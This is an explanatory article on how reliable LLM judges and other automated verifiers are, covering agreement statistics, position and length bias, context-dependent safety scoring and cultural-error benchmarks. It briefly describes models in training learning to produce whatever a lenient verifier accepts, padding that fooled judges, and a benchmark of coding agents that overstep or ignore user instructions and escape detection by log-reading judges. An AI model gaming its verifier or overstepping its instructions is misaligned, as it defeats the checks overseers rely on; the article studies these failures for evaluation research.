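# How reliable are automated verifiers for context-dependent and ethical judgements?

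## What is an automated verifier, and how is its reliability measured?

An automated verifier is a program or model that judges the output of an AI system without a person deciding the case. Its verdict may be a pass or a fail, a score, a label such as "harmful", or a preference for one of two answers. Developers use verifiers when there are too many outputs for people to read, especially to score models on benchmarks and to provide a reward signal for training. Errors in the verifier carry over into the results. A lenient verifier inflates the benchmark score, and a model in training learns to produce whatever the verifier accepts, including outputs it should have rejected.

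Developers now use automated verifiers for two kinds of question. Some have one answer that anyone can check, such as whether 17 times 23 is 391. Others require judgement, such as whether a letter of condolence suits the family that will receive it, or whether a piece of medical advice gives proper weight to a patient's wishes. Verifiers are much more reliable on the first kind.

### Kinds of verifier

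The simplest verifier compares strings. For example, a maths benchmark stores "391" as the reference answer, and a short program checks whether the model's final line matches it. This method, called exact matching, rejects correct answers written in a different form, such as "three hundred and ninety-one". Executable tests check what code does, so they accept correct solutions written in different ways. If a model writes a function to sort a list, the verifier runs it on several lists and checks the results. The function passes if it sorts those lists correctly, even if it has a bug that none of them triggers.

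Neither method is much use for open-ended text such as a travel essay, so developers use an LLM judge, a large language model that receives the output together with instructions for grading it. Some judges also get a reference answer. If the reference answer to a history question is "the Peace of Westphalia", the judge has to decide whether "the treaties signed at Münster and Osnabrück in 1648" means the same thing. References can be wrong or incomplete, and the judge's grades then reflect those errors. Other judges get a rubric, which is a list of criteria. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models use a rubric to score answers from 0 to 100. The rubric covered correctness, instruction following, relevance and completeness, clarity, and any constraints on the writing, and it included a description for each band of about twenty points.

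A pairwise judge compares two answers to the same question, such as two summaries of one news article, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Reward models also rank answers. *JudgeBench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark for testing judges, describes them as scoring each response separately, with the higher-scoring response counted as the preferred one. Given two replies to a customer's complaint, a reward model might return 2.1 for one and 0.4 for the other, with no explanation of either score.

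### How LLM judging arose

In the first systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human graders of chatbots. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and had GPT-4 and 58 human labellers (mostly graduate students) compare the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting. Agreement rose with the difference in quality between the models, from about 70% for similar models to nearly 100% for models far apart.

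Zheng and colleagues also found weaknesses. When they gave each judge two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 23.8% and chose whichever answer came first in 75%. This tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt is called position bias. Padding 23 answers with reworded repetitions fooled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. On ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem independently first and then added its solution to the prompt as a reference. They wrote that their study focused on helpfulness and largely neglected safety. They expected that changing the prompt would extend the method to honesty and harmlessness, but they did not test this.

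Judges have since become much better at identifying objectively correct answers. In 2024, a GPT-4o judge scored 56.57% on *JudgeBench*, where random guessing would score 50%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored above 95%. GPT-4o scored 67% in that study, so part of the apparent rise probably comes from differences in prompt and scoring. The study also found almost no preference for length, with a correlation between length difference and verdict that never exceeded 0.011 across 21 judges. However, it used only one prompt template and did not repeat the 2023 test with padded lists, so it is too early to call length bias solved.

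### Consistency, agreement and validity

"Reliable" can refer to several properties, and a verifier can have one without the others. Consistency means that it returns the same verdict each time it judges the same item. Agreement means that its verdicts match people's, and because people disagree with each other, the result depends on whose verdicts are used for comparison. Validity means that the verdict measures what it is supposed to measure.

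Consistency is the easiest to achieve. A program that always prefers the first of two answers is perfectly consistent, but if the order is random, it will match human preferences only about half the time. Agreement can also arise without validity. If all the harmful messages in a test set contain swear words and none of the harmless ones do, a detector that responds only to swear words will agree with people on the whole set, but it will miss a politely worded threat.

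An LLM judge can be inconsistent, giving different verdicts on the same answers, because a language model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is, and at 0 the output is nearly fixed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that at temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini changed an average of 13.3% and 13.9% of their pairwise verdicts across 29 questions, although the answers stayed the same. Verdicts were nearly stable on most questions, with medians of 4% and 6%, but close to arbitrary on a few, with rates as high as 46% and 56%.

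### Raw agreement, kappa and recall

Suppose a chatbot produces 100 outputs and people mark 15 of them harmful. The judge flags 5 of those 15 and no others.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say harmful | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| People say harmless | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match, here 5 plus 85 out of 100, or 90%. That is only 5 percentage points higher than the 85% a judge would get by flagging nothing.

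Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that would arise if both sides handed out their labels at random, in the proportions they actually used. In this case both would say "harmful" with probability 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075, and both would say "harmless" with probability 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075. So p_e is 0.815, and kappa is 0.085 / 0.185, about 0.46. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, which is exactly what the judge that flags nothing would score.

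Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 5 out of 5, or 100%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the judge flags, 5 out of 15, or 33%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 1 × 0.333 / 1.333 = 0.5. All ten mistakes are lenient errors, in which the judge accepted an output it should have rejected. A judge with ten strict errors would have the same raw agreement, but it would reject acceptable outputs instead of letting harmful ones through.

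Kappa also has a known defect: it can fall sharply when one label dominates, even if raw agreement is high. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Its kappa is 0.80 if half the outputs are harmful, but 0.43 if only 5% are. For this reason *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), whose validation sets have deliberately lopsided labels, omits kappa and reports raw agreement alongside two other coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. These are less sensitive to lopsided labels, but they can still be high when a judge misses most harmful outputs. In the earlier constructed case, where the judge lets through two in three harmful outputs, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is about 0.88. Recall is therefore hard to replace when the rare label is the one that matters.

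### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In the largest comparison of judges so far, Norman and colleagues ran 21 models from nine providers as pairwise judges in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgements over 118 runs. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the standard is human preference; 350 from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and 2,981 from RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. To test consistency, they ran most of the judges three to five times on each MT-Bench and JudgeBench item, with the answers in both orders. They set the temperature to 0 throughout and suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning, so judges that reason before they answer might do better or worse.

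On MT-Bench, every judge scored 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher on exact match (raw agreement with the human label) than on kappa. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance alone does not fully explain it. MT-Bench has three possible labels, and they put chance agreement (p_e) at about one third. Raw agreement of 0.849 would then give a kappa of about 0.77, well above 0.511. Their exact-match figure probably leaves out the items that people called ties, while their kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%, very close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties counted. So perhaps half of the drop comes from ties and half from chance. This does little to restore confidence in the 85% figure, because a tie is also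 a verdict, and judges and people often seem to disagree about ties.

The gap was smaller on JudgeBench, where it averaged 23.7 points, and on RewardBench, where it averaged about 10. Eleven of the 21 judges also moved four or more places in the rankings between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but Llama's fall in the full table of ranks is 15.) Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

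Some of these changes in ranking are probably noise. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges span only 13.5 points of kappa, neighbouring judges differ by an average of 0.6 points, and Llama, in fifth place, scored just 3.3 points higher than the judge in sixteenth. On JudgeBench the spread is 60.4 points, and the gap between Llama's kappa of 0.283 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.875 is a real difference. It is safer to conclude that a judge can match people's preferences about as well as other judges do and still be poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

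Position bias also persists. Norman and colleagues measured it by showing each pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench (1 would mean identical verdicts on every run). Yet swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder form of this pattern, with a test-retest reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

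Norman and colleagues call this a paradox, which is slightly too strong, because a judge that consistently favours the first answer can still give repeatable verdicts. Repeatable judges are not generally worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had the third-highest repeatability on MT-Bench (0.977), little position bias (0.038) and the best kappa. But repeatability is a poor guide to the other measures. Position mattered more on harder items for most judges. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, though the share fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

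From these results the researchers drew up a minimum protocol for testing a judge before deployment. Testers should report kappa or a similar coefficient alongside raw agreement, present every pair in both orders, do at least three runs, and use two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, they should check that position bias is below 0.10 before claiming that the judge is reliable. These precautions are sensible, but they come from English text and a single prompt template, and they don't require testing the judge on questions of tact or fairness.

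### Two local judges against nine people

Tiwari compared consistency and agreement on the same set of answers, using a rating scale instead of the pairs that Norman and colleagues had used. The judges were LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are small enough to run on a local machine. They graded 300 answers to 100 questions, three times each. Nine people graded the same answers without seeing the judges' scores.

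LLaMA-3-8B was more consistent than Qwen2.5-7B, but its scores were further from the human scores. It gave exactly the same score on all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, compared with 92.3% for Qwen. Its correlation with the average human score was 0.275, compared with 0.340 for Qwen, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none. Both models were too generous, LLaMA by an average of 23 points out of 100 and Qwen by nearly 10.

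The correlations behind these averages varied by subject. They were 0.592 and 0.678 on factual questions, but close to zero on reasoning (0.076 and 0.130) and writing (0.156 and 0.132). On mathematics the judges differed, with 0.026 for LLaMA and 0.506 for Qwen. Each category holds only 60 answers, so the individual figures are rough, but both judges had their highest correlation on factual questions.

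These results may not generalise far. Every answer came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. If most of the answers were bad, their quality would have varied little, which would lower the correlations but would not explain why the judges' scores were so generous. The human raters agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. Such close agreement is rare for open-ended text. Perhaps it occurred here because the failures were obvious, in which case the judges missed failures that the human raters easily saw.

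### Separating the judge from what it grades

Raw scores reflect both the quality of the outputs and the tendencies of the judge. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tried to separate the two with a method from educational testing. Item response theory uses exam marks to estimate how able the pupils are and how good the questions are at the same time. For LLM judges, each graded output takes the place of a pupil, and each wording of the judge's prompt takes the place of an exam question.

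The model gives the probability that an output with latent quality θ receives a score of at least k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

The threshold β_k is the quality θ at which the judge has a 50% chance of awarding a score of k or more. The discrimination α sets how sharply that probability rises around the threshold. Both may vary with the prompt's wording, while θ stays the same, so score shifts caused by the wording appear as changes in α and β.

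Choi and colleagues used four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms. They applied two tests to each judge before comparing it with people. Its scores had to distinguish between outputs about equally sharply under every version (a variation below 0.10), and at least 70% of the variance in its estimated qualities had to reflect real differences between outputs rather than estimation error. None of the seven judges passed both tests on every criterion. In rating the fluency of summaries, the variation was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. In judging whether a line of dialogue was understandable, no judge's share of real variance exceeded 53%. More detailed instructions tended to make the judges less sensitive to changes in wording, but barely raised the share of real variance.

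On text, the latent quality inferred from a judge's scores rose with the human scores, but with a different slope. Choi and colleagues call this a calibration mismatch, meaning that the judge tracks the same thing as people but uses the scale differently. On images, the inferred quality sometimes stayed flat or fell as the human scores rose, and the correlation between judge and human ratings was near zero. The researchers call this a validity gap, because the judge seems to respond to something other than what people had in mind. Those same image judges had the highest shares of real variance in the study, between 80% and 96%. Because the latent quality is inferred from the judge's own scores, a high share shows that the judge orders outputs consistently along some scale, but not that the scale measures quality.

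The image results rest on a single judging method, and the analysis covers only ratings, leaving pairwise verdicts for later work. Its practical implication is that a judge with a calibration mismatch should be rescaled and one with a validity gap should be distrusted. For text, rescaling may help less than this advice implies, because correlations with human ratings were only about 0.2 to 0.5, and stretching or shifting a scale does not change the order of the outputs.

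## Why do verifiers fail when the right verdict depends on context?

Whether advice is good can depend on who receives it, unlike the answer to 17 times 23. Advice to put spare savings into shares may be sound for a salaried thirty-year-old and reckless for someone who has to pay for an operation next month. A verifier should pass the same words in the first case and fail them in the second.

Verifiers misjudge context-dependent outputs for at least four reasons. The verifier's input may omit the fact that settles the case. The criterion may not specify how that fact should change the verdict. The evidence may be scattered across a long record. The verifier may also respond to a surface feature that usually goes with a good answer. These causes often occur together, and few studies have tried to separate them.

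### A missing fact

A user told a chatbot that they had lost their job, and later asked it for nearby bridges above a certain height. The chatbot suggested the Brooklyn Bridge. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) note in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* that this reply is inappropriate only in light of the earlier message, because the two messages together hint at a risk of suicide. A judge that receives only the last question and the reply has just a correct answer about geography to assess.

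Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much facts about the user change a safety score in *Safe for Whom?*. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money that anyone might ask. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each with a profile of 14 demographic details. OpenAI's o3 scored every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with a client's profile in the prompt.

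The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For medium-vulnerability users, scores fell by about a point on the health answers and stayed roughly the same on the financial ones. Low-vulnerability users got scores between 5 and 6. The direction of these differences was the same for all three models in both fields. However, nobody compared o3's scores with human ratings. A profile full of debts and illnesses might lower a score even when the advice is suitable, so the two-point drop may overstate the danger.

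### A criterion that leaves the case open

In the American insurance case *Snell*, the court had to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and Judge Kevin Newsom asked an LLM what the word ordinarily means. Landscaping can mean shaping land for its looks or looking after natural features, among other things. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that the model's response pushed aside the rival readings on which the dispute depended, and presented a choice about what the word should cover as an empirical fact. An LLM judge does something similar when it has to answer yes or no to a vaguely worded criterion.

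*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) measured how far judges diverge on criteria of this kind. The advice set had 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as setting a credit limit: 50 originals and five versions of each, with names, places and currencies changed to those of other cultures. A smaller violence set had 56 requests involving violence, self-harm, crime and similar harms. GPT-4o-mini answered all the requests, and the researchers translated the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate.

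Six judges then answered yes or no on six criteria, without reference answers. They were Claude Haiku 4.5, Command A, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini itself. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but takes any number of raters. For the English answers, the six judges agreed with one another as follows:

| Criterion | Violence set: alpha | Raw agreement | Advice set: alpha | Raw agreement |
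|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 95% | 0.40 | 99.8% |
| Helpfulness | 0.78 | 90% | 0.19 | 90% |
| Safety | 0.60 | 92% | −0.04 | 74% |
| Explanation | 0.52 | 77% | 0.54 | 77% |
| Warnings | 0.52 | 81% | 0.13 | 82% |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.03 | 54% | 0.19 | 85% |

The contrast is clearest in the violence set. Across all six languages, alpha was between 0.89 and 0.93 for refusal, which is visible in the wording of the answer, but between −0.04 and 0.03 for cultural sensitivity. The cultural sensitivity criterion is probably part of the problem. It requires accurate and respectful handling of any cultural details in the prompt, but GPT-4o-mini mostly refused these requests with standard phrases, and the criterion doesn't specify whether a stock refusal that ignores those details should pass.

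In the advice set GPT-4o-mini almost never refused, so alpha for refusal is unstable there. It ranges from 0.05 to 0.60 across languages, while raw agreement never drops below 99%. (The published advice figures for French and Farsi are identical on all six criteria, which looks like a copying error.)

For safety, alpha was slightly below zero in every language. Much of this comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it in regulated fields. Haiku matched the other judges on only 45% of answers. Based on the published pairwise averages, the other five matched one another on about 93%, largely because they labelled nearly everything safe. Haiku's verdicts fit the wording of the criterion rather well, since the criterion lists "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences" as an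 example of unsafe content. It leaves unclear whether that covers all financial advice or only careless advice.

A single judge can also apply both readings. When asked for the likely credit score of a 34-year-old woman in Nairobi, GPT-4o-mini replied in one sentence with a range of 700 to 750. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the English reply safe but labelled the Hindi translation unsafe because it gave a definite answer in a regulated field without an explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

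Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each advice answer in ten ways, and they treated a change of verdict as inconsistency. That is too strict for some criteria. Shortening an answer to a sentence or two may remove its explanation, and making it more cautious may add something like a warning, so a different verdict could be correct. Apart from a small manual check, the study has no human labels, so it measures how often judges agree but not which of them are correct.

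### Evidence scattered through a long record

Suppose a coding agent has to move a function into a new file and update every file that uses it. It moves the function in step 4 and updates the two files that use it in steps 9 and 15. In step 31, after a failed test, it restores the one fixed in step 9 to its old state. No single step looks like a failure, so the judge has to work out that step 31 undid step 9.

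Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, built a benchmark of about 7,400 coding tasks to find out how often agents overstep or ignore what the user asked for. Ordinary programs detect seven of its eleven kinds of misbehaviour, for example by comparing the files before and after a run. For the other four, an LLM judge reads the agent's log. To validate the judges, three annotators labelled 200 runs, and the researchers compared the majority label with the verdicts of three models. These are the results for the two better ones:

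| What the judge checks | Gemini 3 Flash: agreement | Kappa | Claude Sonnet 4.5: agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent read the required files and no others | 96.5% | 0.85 | 85.0% | 0.08 |
| Agent followed the instructions | 72.0% | 0.37 | 68.5% | −0.12 |
| Agent left its working environment intact | 92.5% | −0.01 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| Agent used reasonable resources | 93.5% | −0.02 | 98.0% | −0.01 |

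Do and colleagues attribute the poor result on instructions to the need to track every action in a long log and reason about the combined outcome. Length can't be the whole difficulty, because identifying which files the agent read also requires the entire log. That check can be done as separate look-ups against a list, whereas judging whether the agent followed instructions requires considering the combined effect of its steps. They did not vary the length of the logs, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

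The high agreement on the environment and on resources is misleading. Violations were rare, and the researchers attribute the low kappas mainly to the lopsided labels, which do depress kappa. But if agreement and kappa both come from the same 200 runs, 92.5% agreement on the environment with a kappa of −0.01 is possible only if Gemini 3 Flash and the annotators never flagged the same run. The same is true for resources, so the best judge would have found none of the violations that people marked in either category. The only evidence that judges can reliably spot discrete actions is one judge's result on one check, the reading of files.

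### A surface signal

A judge can also base its verdict on a feature that tends to accompany good answers but doesn't make them good. In the safety-criteria study, one judge marked a decision on a loan application from Mumbai as culturally sensitive because the text used the correct symbol for the Indian rupee and showed no insensitivity. The correct symbol is weak evidence of cultural sensitivity, because almost any language model would use it, as would a writer who knows Mumbai. It also doesn't help a judge assess tone, connotation or fit, where a local reader would notice the more serious errors.

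Length is a more common signal. Thorough answers tend to be long, so a judge that rewards length will often be right, but it will also reward answers that are long because they are full of irrelevant material. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length when judges compared answers in pairs, but Williams and colleagues did find one when judges scored medical answers on a scale.

### Five judges and six clinicians in Rwanda

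The medical answers came from an earlier study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, in which five LLMs and local clinicians responded to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Williams and colleagues used 524 query-response pairs, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Their panel had six bilingual general practitioners from Butaro District Hospital, with three to five years' experience.

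The clinicians worked in two groups, each with two evaluators and a supervisor. The evaluators scored every response from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, then discussed any scores that were more than a point apart. The researchers dropped 18 pairs that the evaluators could not settle, which left 506, the number in the earlier study.

The five judges were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-OSS and MedGemma, a medical model. All received the same prompt, which contained the full rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction to disregard length. A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

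Claude met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on 3, GPT-5 on 2 (or 1, according to the paper's discussion section), Gemini on 1 and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on 8 criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on 8. Equivalence concerns average scores, so a model can meet the standard and still disagree with clinicians on individual responses. On those, the mean kappa was 0.22 between a model and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two models.

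The researchers then combined the judges into juries, whose score is a weighted average of the judges' scores. A jury with equal weights achieved equivalence on one criterion. For the other two juries, the researchers chose the weights that brought the scores closest to the clinicians'. Minimising the absolute errors produced weights of 0.45 for Claude, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.16 for MedGemma, and equivalence on five criteria. Minimising the squared errors produced weights of 0.65 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-5, and equivalence on four. Those two weights add up to 0.81, although the method requires a total of 1. The researchers appear to have tested the juries on the same scores they had used to set the weights, so the gain of one criterion over Claude alone might not hold on new data.

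No judge or jury matched the clinicians on potential for demographic bias. The judges gave virtually every response a perfect score, whereas the clinicians saw bias in some of them. The judges did better on understanding of local context, so their failure did not extend to everything specific to Rwanda. Perhaps the bias criterion was too vague. It covers bias by age, gender, ethnicity and similar factors, but the paper's summary of it does not say when clinicians are right to treat patients differently by age or sex, as they often are.

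Three of the five judges rewarded length much more than the clinicians did, despite the instruction about it. For each additional unit of standardised length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.20 for the clinicians and GPT-5, 1.11 for MedGemma, 1.98 for GPT-OSS, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. All the judges except GPT-5 were too lenient about irrelevant content, but not similarly lenient about omissions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, however, noticed that Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to overlook missing warnings, so judges don't seem to be generally good at spotting omissions.

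Language affected the judges differently. In Kinyarwanda, MedGemma's scores were 0.24 points further from the clinicians' scores and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further, but GPT-OSS's were 0.13 points closer. The gap barely changed for the equal-weight jury. Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about 12 cents per response in either language, roughly 1/75 of the $9.17 paid to a clinician. An agreed score required two evaluators and a supervisor, so it cost more than $9.17 if each of them received that fee.

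The clinicians are also an imperfect standard, because they were much more likely to give high scores to responses written by fellow clinicians (odds ratio 2.65). Some of the judges' apparent errors may come from this preference.

### What more context can repair

Williams and colleagues think that a prompt with Rwandan clinical guidelines, local disease patterns and worked examples might narrow the gap, but they did not try one. In a more general test, *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) added invented details about the user to 1,881 underspecified questions from five datasets. For "Is coffee good for you?", one detail was whether the user has hypertension. LLM judges compared pairs of answers with and without the details, and people did the same for a sample of the questions.

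With the details, agreement rose by 3 to 10 percentage points among the LLM judges and by about 3 to 5 among people. The share of verdicts that evaluators justified by surface features such as style fell by 5 to 7 points, and some pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. People who saw the details also had to check both answers against each detail before choosing, and this step may itself have raised their agreement. The LLM judges had no such step, and their agreement rose more. The models date from 2024, but the result supports the idea that missing facts cause part of the disagreement.

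However, the judge needs access to the relevant fact. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five details from the client's profile to the question, choosing either those that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the generic safety score and the score for the particular client. The experiment tested whether the answering models gave safer advice, but the result also matters for judges, because a judge that reads only the conversation has only the information the user chose to disclose.

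More facts about the woman in Nairobi would not have settled whether a bare credit estimate is unsafe, because that requires a decision about the rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two remedies from American law. One adds instructions on how to interpret a rule, modelled on the canons that constrain judges, and the other rewrites the rule repeatedly until models apply it more consistently. Both showed initial promise in reducing ambiguity, but neither can show that the chosen reading is right, because a model could also apply a bad rule consistently.

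Medical judges with more detailed criteria have done better than those in Rwanda. In OpenAI's HealthBench, where clinicians wrote criteria for each case, GPT-4.1 reportedly matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a structured judge closely reproduced physicians' ratings of answers to patients' questions about procedures, though it does not claim equivalence. Expert rubrics like these both supply medical context and make the criteria more precise, so we can't tell from these results which of the two helped.

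Extra context could even make verdicts on a long log worse, because it gives the judge more to search. Breaking the task into separate checks, each with its own evidence, looks more promising because Gemini 3 Flash did so well on file reading. Do and colleagues did not test this for instruction following.

Judges' reliance on surface signals, such as style and length, is the hardest cause of failure to fix by changing the prompt. Adding details to the prompt in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment reduced the reliance on style by only a few points, and in the Rwanda study three judges strongly preferred longer answers despite the explicit instruction. Judges may not use the right information when the prompt supplies it, and some override even a reference answer.

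## Can a verifier recognise cultural errors?

A text can get its checkable details right, like the rupee symbol in the Mumbai loan decision, and still seem wrong to a local reader. To catch such errors, a verifier needs to know local expectations and associations, and much of that knowledge is unwritten. Researchers have recently begun to test LLM judges against native speakers on such errors.

### Thin and thick errors

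The anthropologist Clifford Geertz popularised the term "thick description" in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), borrowing it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Their example was a boy who briefly closes one eye. A thin description records only the eyelid's movement, while a thick description also records whether it was a twitch, a wink to a friend or a parody of somebody else's wink. An observer can't tell these apart without understanding what the people involved mean by them.

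Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI-generated images in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They concluded that thin evaluations alone can't measure how well an image represents a culture, and called for more interpretive methods alongside them.

*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether LLM judges can find cultural errors, adapted the framework to text. Thin errors can be checked against a fact or a rule of grammar, while thick errors lie in connotation, fit, tone or missing context. For example, a story set in Bangladesh might send its main character to a coffee shop when any local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Bangladesh has coffee shops, so the detail isn't false. Another story might describe jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where many readers associate the scent with funerals and spirits.

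### How JuICE collected its errors

JuICE covers the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B wrote stories, suggested creative ideas and gave how-to advice in English for all four countries, and also in Korean, Indonesian and Bengali for the last three. Each of these seven combinations of country and language has 150 responses, for a total of 1,050. Another model then corrected the grammar so that simple slips would not dominate.

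Forty-four native speakers, each of whom had spent at least half their life in the country, looked for errors in two stages. In the first, two of them independently read each response, highlighted every passage (or span) that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. In the second, the other annotator reviewed each span a person had found, and both annotators reviewed each span a model had found. A span entered the benchmark only if every reviewer accepted it. This left 7,470 error spans, about seven per response, and 40.5% of them were thick.

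The consensus rule makes each recorded error fairly trustworthy, but it discards debatable ones. Averaged over the seven settings, reviewers accepted about 76% of the spans found by another person and about 89% of those found by a model. They accepted the lowest share of human-found spans in the American responses, at 64%. People also found the highest proportion of thick errors in these responses (nearly 70%), so the rule probably removes thick errors more often than thin ones.

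Models also helped create the standard. People marked an average of only 2.26 errors per response in the first stage, so many of the seven in the final set must have come from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. If 2.26 is the total for both annotators, the models contributed at least two-thirds. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rewrote the annotations, merged duplicates and sorted the errors into categories. On a sample of 191 errors, its categories agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.56, about the same as the 0.59 between people.

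The raters came mainly from universities and from Prolific, a recruitment platform. Eight of the ten Korean raters were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi raters were men. Older or rural readers might object to different things, but the benchmark has no second pool of raters for comparison.

### How many errors the judges find

A judge rarely highlights exactly the same words as an annotator, so JuICE counts two spans as a match if the number of words they share, divided by the number that appear in either, exceeds 0.2. One recorded error is the nine-word span "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace". If a judge highlights only "harbinger of peace", the result is 3/9, or 0.33, which counts as a match. Highlighting only "jasmine" gives 1/9, or 0.11, which is too low.

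The researchers chose 0.2 because it best matched the decisions of another model, which compared the explanations as well as the spans. The two methods agreed with an F1 of 0.79, so the rule will sometimes credit a judge that highlighted the right words for the wrong reason.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1 score, 0.51. It found 55% of the errors (recall), and 46% of the spans it flagged were errors (precision). GPT-5.5 followed with an F1 of 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 had higher precision than Gemini, 0.55, but lower recall, 0.36. The measured precision is probably too low for every judge, because a real error that the annotators overlooked or disagreed about counts as a false positive.

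Recall varied with the type of error. The ranges below cover the six judges with the best F1.

| Type of error | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic (thin) | Using the Indonesian word for soybeans to mean soy milk | 0.36–0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy (thin) | Naming a degree that an Indonesian university doesn't offer | 0.38–0.69 |
| Cultural specificity (thick) | Treating "religious activities" in Indonesia as a synonym for Islamic study | 0.28–0.47 |
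| Cultural connotation (thick) | Describing the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace | 0.25–0.55 |
| Cultural missingness (thick) | Leaving Catholicism and Confucianism out of Indonesia's minority religions | 0.19–0.31 |

Two further thick categories are cultural incoherence, where real elements don't belong together, and implicit linguistic errors, which are failures of tone or register.

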